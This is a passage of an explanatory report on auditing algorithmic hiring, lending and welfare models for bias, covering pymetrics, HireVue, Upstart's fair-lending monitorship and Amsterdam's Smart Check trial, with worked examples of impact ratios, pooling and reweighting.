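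Nothing in the software prevented a careless data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against mistakes and misconduct.

The auditors also found a potential problem with missing data. Some people skip games or parts of them, and Black players had more missing data than others. The software filled each gap with the median value for all players, which could make groups look more alike than they are. The auditors repeated the bias test with six other ways of filling the gaps. The ratios barely changed, and the model they tested met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile.

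The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to a list of exclusions. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, so they did not consider other definitions of fairness or combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, which they felt unqualified to judge. The audit also excluded models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients and the company's yearly checks on models in use.

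The audit's biggest weakness was that it left out the yearly checks. The auditors could not directly check whether the bias set resembled real job seekers, since it included only people who had applied to pymetrics's clients and answered the survey. pymetrics supplied some reassuring evidence, such as a study suggesting that willingness to answer did not depend on demographic group. But the auditors were also reassured by the company's promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed, without having checked whether it kept that promise.

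Their summary states that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The evidence supported this well for the bias set, but a reader could easily assume it covered real applicants too. Frida Polli of pymetrics described the audit in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* as a way to ensure the tests had no disparate impact on race or gender. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a think tank's comparison of early audits, praised the audit's depth but noted that it disclosed no specific bias statistics for finished models. A client could learn that pymetrics ran its test properly, but not how far above 0.8 its models scored.

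### Four million real applications

pymetrics later gave its records to a second group of academics, on terms that let the company remove confidential information from their paper but not block it. Few vendors have allowed anything similar. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

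Across all applications, the tool passed 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were higher, so every group's ratio was above four-fifths. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pass rate, all positions combined | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
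|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

A tenth of the positions accounted for a quarter of applications from Black applicants because those positions were large. Each received about 490 such applications, compared with at most about 170 at the other positions tested. This is partly a result of the method, since a significance test detects a given gap more easily when there are more applicants.

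Most of these applicants faced more than a marginal gap. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if Black applicants to the 82 positions had passed at the same rate as the most successful group, the tool would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, which means the overall ratio of their pass rate to the most successful group's was at most 0.71. Adverse impact against women was much rarer, appearing in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested.

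The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. They left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, because samples that small provide little evidence, so those positions may or may not have had adverse impact. The other 690 tested positions may also have had adverse impact, because the test could miss a serious gap in a position with 40 applicants.

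Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite risk of false alarms. Even if the tool treated two groups identically everywhere, 772 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 39 significant gaps in one direction or the other. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets a stricter limit, so that on average no more than 5% of the significant results are false alarms. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of all positions. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common the problem was. But an employer looking at its own position has no reason to correct for 771 others, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to an enforcement agency choosing whom to investigate.

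The tool's records don't include race for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect their figures to understate the problem, since they could not count affected applicants of unknown race or test positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of people and positions affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

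### How combined figures hide a gap

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a significant gap and fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures show no gap. A group B applicant rejected for one job does not benefit from group B being favored for the other. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

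Gaps in the pymetrics data mostly ran in one direction, so they did not cancel out like this. Instead, positions with little or no gap diluted them, as other employers' records can in New York's pooled audits.

pymetrics knew that positions should be tested separately. Its own testing guide, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, told staff to calculate the ratios for each position and location. But when the company's researchers published results from real applicants, they reported averages across many jobs and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and the example of the two jobs shows why that should be the default. Pooled figures are still useful where a position has too few applicants to test, provided that the auditor labels them as pooled.

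### Why models that passed could fail in use

Pooling explains why the company's published averages looked better than the results for individual positions. But pymetrics tested each model separately before release, so pooling does not explain why models that had passed the bias test later showed adverse impact.

A difference in cutoffs is also an unlikely explanation. Bommasani and colleagues treated scores below 0.5 as rejections, which matches the lower of the two cutoffs pymetrics tested. Some employers divided applicants into finer bands, and a stricter cutoff could have produced larger gaps there. The records include the scores, so the researchers could have checked this by recalculating the ratios at other cutoffs.

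Chance may have played a small part. The software tries many combinations of game results against the same bias set, and some will pass partly by chance. With more than 10,000 people in the set, chance could lift a true ratio of 0.77 above 0.80, but it could hardly lift a ratio of 0.60 that far. The average gap of 29 points is far too large for chance to be the main cause.

The most likely explanation is that the bias set did not resemble the people who applied. It combined players from many countries and occupations, while a bank's graduate scheme or a warehouse attracts a particular group. If a bank finds its white applicants through selective universities and its Black applicants through an open job fair, the two groups may differ in ways that the bias set doesn't reflect. The model can then produce very different results for them, even if nobody has changed it.

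Researchers could test this explanation with the company's records. Only 555 models served the 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. If the same model had a ratio of 0.95 at one position and 0.65 at another, and both had plenty of applicants, the difference would have to come from who applied. Researchers could also rescore the original bias set with the models that showed adverse impact. If the models still passed, the test had worked as designed, but on people unlike the actual applicants. If they failed, pymetrics had released them without a proper test or under different rules. Some models may have had customised tests, and others may predate the process that the auditors examined in 2020.

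It is also unclear what happened to the promised checks after release. A model with a low ratio may have been in use for a few months before pymetrics replaced it, or for the whole four years. The records include application dates, so an analysis by year could show which. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data only until the end of 2025 and had to delete it within 24 hours of their contract expiring. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, would now have to do this analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study.

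Bommasani and colleagues stress that adverse impact does not prove an employer broke the law. They had no data on whether applicants would have done the jobs well, and could not tell whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that served the employer as well with smaller gaps between groups. They also did not know whom the employers finally hired. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force, and London was the most common city in the data.

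### Rejection by every employer

A bias test on one model also can't show whether the same people are rejected from every position they apply to. Among applicants to four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have led to only about 3% being rejected from all four. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the tool rejected about 4%, or roughly 20 people, from all ten.

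Some correlation is natural, since a person who suits one job may well suit a similar one. But Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess when they reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies did not all use one vendor, but the jobs and applicants also differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for almost a year, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. An applicant rejected by a bank could therefore apply to an insurer and receive the same score from the same model.

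The researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 models, and every person received at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant would have to apply to about 25 positions within a realistic range to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them to one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Each employer could have an accurate report that its own model met the four-fifths rule, and none of those reports would show that the models tend to reject the same people.

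### HireVue: a narrower audit and a broader claim

HireVue, a larger vendor that scores recorded video interviews, published an audit in January 2021 that it had hired ORCAA to conduct. ORCAA is a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of unfair algorithms. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments to rank candidates for early-career jobs. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates, and reviewed the company's documents. According to Brookings, ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate the models.

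The process still revealed that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, often because the answers were very short, and did so at different rates for different ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave answers such as "I don't know". After confirming that its training data included enough short answers, HireVue began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to human review. It is unclear whether those candidates then did better or worse.

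ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that its review was not a comprehensive audit, that the use it had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, and that it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete. ORCAA checked that the software's scores matched those trained human reviewers would have given, but if the reviewers were biased, accurate software would reproduce their bias.

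HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the favourable sentence and called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but left out ORCAA's warnings. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) used the episode to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are simply good publicity. Brookings said that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and suggested that under proper standards the work might count as a case study or review instead. That judgement is fair about the method but a little hard on ORCAA, whose report states its limits plainly.

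Those limits took some effort to find. ORCAA's announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue to download the report, and according to Brookings, HireVue put it behind a nondisclosure agreement. HireVue has since commissioned broader audits from DCI Consulting, covering race, sex and combinations of the two. The Northeastern auditors secured the right to publish before they began, so anyone who heard that pymetrics had passed could read the exclusions on the auditors' website.

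## Upstart: an outside monitor for a lending model

In December 2020 the lending company Upstart agreed to let an outside monitor test its credit model repeatedly over about two years, and promised to adopt the changes the monitor recommended. This was closer scrutiny than the pymetrics audit had involved. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white ones, and then found a version that would have narrowed the gap. By then Upstart had replaced the model, and the two sides never agreed on how accurate a fairer version had to be.

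Upstart mainly sells software that scores people who apply for personal loans, and partner banks lend most of the money. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), those banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021.

### A dispute about colleges

The law firm Relman Colfax served as monitor and published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first (2021) traces the dispute to February 2020. The Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, had requested Upstart quotes for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both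 changed during the test, and that these changes explained about half the differences. SBPC disputed this explanation, which in any case did not account for the remaining differences.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, joined SBPC in pressing Upstart. At the time, the company sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their entrants' average test scores. Over 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half.

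Before the monitor began testing, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so it is unclear whether these changes narrowed any gap.

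### What the contract required

Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid for the monitor's work, up to $1.75 million in total. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause. But if the work cost more than $600,000 in the first year, the parties would negotiate savings, possibly including fewer reports.

The monitor chose the tests after consulting both sides. Upstart had to supply the data and documents the tests required but could withhold source code and other technical secrets that the monitor did not reasonably need. The monitor built a working copy of the model for its experiments and planned to confirm promising results in Upstart's own systems.

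Upstart promised to adopt each recommendation within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, LDF and SBPC could end the agreement, and their promise not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination would lapse. Neither side could ask a court to enforce the recommendations. The only real sanction was therefore the threat of a discrimination lawsuit, and the strength of that threat depended on discrimination law.

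The contract also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the public can learn that a ratio fell below 0.90, but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The published results of New York's hiring audits, though flawed in other ways, include the actual ratios.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders usually don't know an applicant's race. The monitor used estimates that Upstart supplied, which Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes. They came from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the CFPB has also used. It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with information about where each group lives:

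P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the even odds from the surname by three gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the applicant is Black. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

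The monitor then counted the person as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one, rather than assigning them to one race. In Upstart's data, sex was estimated from first names and age was taken from dates of birth, with 62 as the dividing line. The monitor did not test results for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

Counting each applicant as partly Black and partly white, according to estimated probabilities, can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose every applicant is either Black or white, and 1,000 applicants each have a 75% probability of being Black while another 1,000 each have a 25% probability. If the lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants in both sets, the true impact ratio is 0.80. But the overall approval rates for the two sets are 42.5% and 47.5%, and weighting them by the probabilities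 gives estimated rates of 43.75% for Black applicants and 46.25% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95.

If the Upstart estimates erred in this direction, the real gap for Black applicants was wider than the monitor measured, and its more reassuring results for other groups are less reliable. The monitor could also have overstated the gap, if Black applicants did better than white applicants with similar names and addresses.

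### Gaps in approvals and prices

Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. Pricing software turns the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects anyone whose rate would exceed every eligible lender's maximum.

For approvals, the monitor calculated impact ratios and treated any ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. It chose a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule partly because developers can adjust and retest an automated model more easily than most hiring procedures. For prices, it divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of all rates, and set the limit at 0.30. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, one group's average rate could be up to 1.8 points higher than another's without exceeding the limit.

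The monitor calculated the 2021 results, and the 2022 ones are Upstart's own, as given in Relman Colfax's third report (2022).

| Group | Approvals, early 2021 | Approvals, early 2022 | Interest rates, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Ratio below 0.90 | Ratio below 0.90 | Worse, but within the limit |
| Hispanic applicants | Favourable | Worse, but within the limit | Worse, but within the limit |
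| Women | Worse, but within the limit | Worse, but within the limit | Worse, but within the limit |
| Asian and Pacific Islander applicants | Favourable | No adverse gap reported | Favourable |
| Applicants aged 62 or over | Favourable | No adverse gap reported | Favourable |

The monitor confirmed the gap for Black applicants in data from the third quarter of 2021. Its analysis included only people who met at least one bank's entry requirements, so those requirements did not cause the gap. For the 2021 results, the monitor used the limits of a large partner bank that accepted unusually high interest rates. With a stricter bank's limits, the gap in approvals would probably be larger and the gap in prices smaller.

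The monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced higher rates, by amounts within its limit. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) nevertheless states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

The monitor did not adjust the results for credit scores, because doing so would have assumed that the scores were justified. Upstart called racial gaps in approvals an industry-wide problem rooted in racial inequities, including in credit scores (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). That is plausible, and the monitor had often seen similar gaps in other lenders' models. But Upstart could still be at fault if it could have narrowed the gap without harming its business.

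### Testing for stand-ins for race, sex and age

A lender may not use race or a close proxy for it as an input. A close proxy is a variable that improves the model's predictions solely or largely because it reveals race. To look for proxies, the monitor trained simpler models to predict borrowers' race, sex and age group from Upstart's input variables. It then compared the models' F1 scores with those of random guesses based on each group's share of borrowers.

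| Characteristic | Random guess | Best model using Upstart's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter, and no single variable stood out as a predictor of either. The gain for age was large, so the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the variables that best predicted age. Those variables still improved the predictions in at least one group, so they were not just stand-ins for age. As a precaution, Upstart agreed to cap variables such as graduation year more tightly, so that the model treats all graduates from before a certain date alike.

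These tests examined the inputs one by one and all together, but not the combinations that a machine learning model forms internally. Several harmless variables could combine into a postcode-like pattern, and the monitor acknowledged that it could not rule this out.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Because the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, retrained the model with different settings and measured each version's error and approval gaps. It would reject a version that created a serious gap for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for some groups.

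Two candidates from this search, Model 2 and Model 4, illustrate the choice. The figures compare each with Upstart's existing model. Upstart kept its error measure secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a one-point difference in error matters.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure not published | At least 0.90 |
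| Accepted loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have directly increased its income while its partners bore the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which makes any model that disagrees with that model look worse. The monitor had evidence against that assumption, since all three models predicted more defaults among past borrowers than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least.

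The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It was as good as the existing model at predicting default, so its extra error seems to have come mostly from predicting early repayment. Early repayment costs investors interest, but it doesn't suggest that a borrower can't afford the loan. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who would default but wrongly flagged fewer who would pay.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

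Suppose a lender tests two models on the same five batches of past loans, where a lower error is better.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each batch | 470, 490, 500, 510, 530 | 474, 495, 505, 515, 536 |
| Average error | 500 | 505 |
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 46% |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The monitor first measures how much Model A's error varies between batches. The standard deviation is 22.4, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 10 for the average. The monitor would expect Model A's average error on new data to fall between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time. Model B's average of 505 is inside that range, so the monitor would recommend switching to it.

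Upstart's method compares the models batch by batch. Model B is worse by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points, an average of 5 with a standard error of 0.3. Chance can't plausibly explain such a consistent difference, so Upstart would keep Model A.

Upstart's test is better for determining whether Model B is less accurate. Some batches are harder for any model, and comparing the models directly removes that shared variation. But with enough data, this test will detect even a trivial loss of accuracy. The monitor instead tests whether the loss is small compared with the variation the lender already accepts.

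The monitor's method has a weakness, because its tolerance depends on how many tests the lender runs. The real Upstart model had a standard error of 10 points with five batches. With the 15 or more batches that Upstart normally used, the standard error would be closer to 5, and Model 2 would only just qualify. A point would be worth the same to investors in both cases. The parties could have avoided this by agreeing in advance on a maximum loss of profit or increase in defaults.

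Upstart argued that its business depends on accurate predictions, because lenders and investors will take their money elsewhere if loans underperform. The monitor replied that developers optimise the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure, so alternatives will usually score slightly worse. If an alternative has to match the existing model's accuracy exactly, a lender will "rarely if ever" switch, however thoroughly it searches. Some other lenders accept alternatives that score up to 5% worse on their accuracy measures, the same decline they would tolerate before rebuilding a model.

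The monitor also tested whether a small loss lasts. It trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the other on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the other on two of the five batches of later loans. This supports the monitor's view only weakly, because the test covered one later quarter and the monitor had used data from that quarter and beyond to choose the fairer model's variables, which may have improved that model's results.

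### Overtaken by an update

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished analysing Model 2. The analysis used data on applicants from early 2021, and the report appeared in September 2022. An alternative to Model 2 would have been no use by then, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search and accuracy range to each future version.

The original schedule called for seven reports after the first, but the monitor published only three. Confidentiality safeguards made its tests much slower than similar work inside a company. An outside auditor who needs more than a year to find a better model can't keep up with a vendor that updates regularly. So the vendor has to search for better models as part of each release, and the auditor can then check the results.

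Upstart adopted most of this procedure. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), it improved the testing it does before every update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and searched for alternatives when a ratio fell below it. However, it refused to accept alternatives within the monitor's accuracy range. Upstart maintained that its stricter standard could still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this claim. Upstart also developed a technique in which a second model detects disparities during training and helps reduce them. To limit costs, it planned to use this technique mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, so a model at 0.82 would normally get only the older search.

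Upstart also proposed to help underserved borrowers through a special purpose credit program, which the law allows for disadvantaged groups. The program would have offered some applicants lower rates based on their neighbourhoods. LDF, SBPC and the monitor declined to collaborate on it or endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute over accuracy unresolved.

The monitorship improved Upstart's testing and gave the public an unusually detailed account of how to test a credit model. It is unclear whether Upstart approved any more Black applicants as a result, because no public report gives the impact ratio before and after the changes.

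### What US lending law now requires

The monitor based its accuracy range on what it thought a court would accept under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). For decades, regulators read that law as covering disparate impact, so a lender could be liable if its model disadvantaged a protected group and either served no legitimate business need or had a less discriminatory alternative that served the need. The test in the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Upstart and the monitor in effect disagreed about how accurate an alternative model had to be to meet the need "as well".

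The CFPB has now rejected that reading. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, and the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the changes, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but the CFPB adopted them as proposed. The final rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability.

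The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording that supports such claims under some other discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. The CFPB's argument has some force because the old regulation appealed to the Act's legislative history, but such a long record is hard to dismiss.

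The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. Upstart's proposal relied on neighbourhoods, so it is less clear how the new limits would affect it.

Lenders still have some legal reasons to search for alternatives. The CFPB changed its regulation, not the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders need to test for close proxies, though that does not require them to look for a fairer model. States have their own laws against credit discrimination.

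The Fair Housing Act gives mortgage lenders a stronger reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, and the CFPB's rule does not change the ruling. The Act covers loans for buying or improving a home, but the CFPB's 2020 letter to Upstart describes a model for unsecured personal loans, many of which the Act does not cover. If LDF and SBPC negotiated the same agreement over those loans today, their threat to sue would be weaker.

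## Amsterdam's welfare model: bias that moved between test and use

In 2023 Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An early version was biased against migrants, so the city corrected it and tested it again. The results for people with Western and non-Western nationalities were then almost equal. When the model began screening real applications, however, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and the city stopped the trial before the end of the year. Upstart's monitor had struggled with a model that kept changing, but Amsterdam used the same corrected model in the test and the trial.

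Amsterdam was unusually open about the project, giving its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the officials. The officials could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, although the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

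### A model trained on people already under suspicion

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real error, and projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

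The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

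The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with these records. First, the city admitted that its staff had some latitude in deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy". Second, more than half the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The model therefore learned to tell good applications from bad among people whom someone already suspected, but the city planned to use it on every applicant.

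### The reviewers approved and the recipients' council refused

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000. All three approved the project. It is unclear how much of their work was testing and how much was reading documents.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not approve. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account of the project on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council's objections of March 2022. Members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud, and said the city was using citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers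 removed age and some other variables and carried on.

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. That is a little unfair. The council's objection about proportionality would have applied even if the model had treated every group alike, so no bias test could have resolved it.

### Which error to equalise

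Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. If the model wrongly flags 14 of every 100 Dutch applicants, it should also wrongly flag 14 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. The city reasoned that groups should bear the burden of unjustified investigations equally. The journalists' figures for the original model show how much depended on this choice.

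| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but against Dutch people by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

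In May 2022 the developers ran this model on applications from the previous year, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, men were 14% more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

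### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the developers gave some training cases more influence than others. The standard recipe, known as reweighting, gives each case the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of such cases we would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is their actual share. In an invented example of 1,000 past investigations, 600 were of people with a Western nationality, and 45% of those were worth investigating. The other 400 were of people with other nationalities, and 60% of those were worth investigating.

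| | Cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

After weighting, 51% of the cases in each group count as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of error. Amsterdam's weights shifted the data in the same directions.

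This correction removes a bias if caseworkers had been too quick to label migrants' applications as suspect, but if the difference in the records was real, it removes accurate information from the model and somebody is harmed. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured that harm in simulations of medical screening with accurate records. Reweighting brought two groups' rates of missed cases closer together. But where the group with more illness was a minority, about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of that group's patients, some 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have noticed nothing. In welfare screening, a flag is a burden rather than a benefit, so the equivalent harm would be extra flags for people with a Western nationality.

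In Amsterdam's internal tests, the reweighted model showed almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between men and women remained because nobody had tried to correct it. Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

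In spring 2023 the city published an entry for the model in the Algorithm Register. The entry states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. After an edit in September 2025, the entry still included both claims and listed the model's status as "out of use".

### The live trial

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model between spring and late summer 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model sent more people to investigators than before, but those investigations were hardly any more likely to find a problem.

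In Goelzer's milder account, the model appeared to outperform the old method, wrong flags decreased, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reported decrease in wrong flags is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with the same success rate must produce more wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

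The evidence of bias may be inconclusive, however. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% higher rate. The significance test used for hiring tools gives a z of 1.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, z would be 2.1, just past the usual threshold for significance. A trial of this size could quite reliably detect a twofold difference between groups of similar size, but not a difference of a fifth.

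De Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the trial instead, and the city council backed him the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 in addition to Deloitte's fee.

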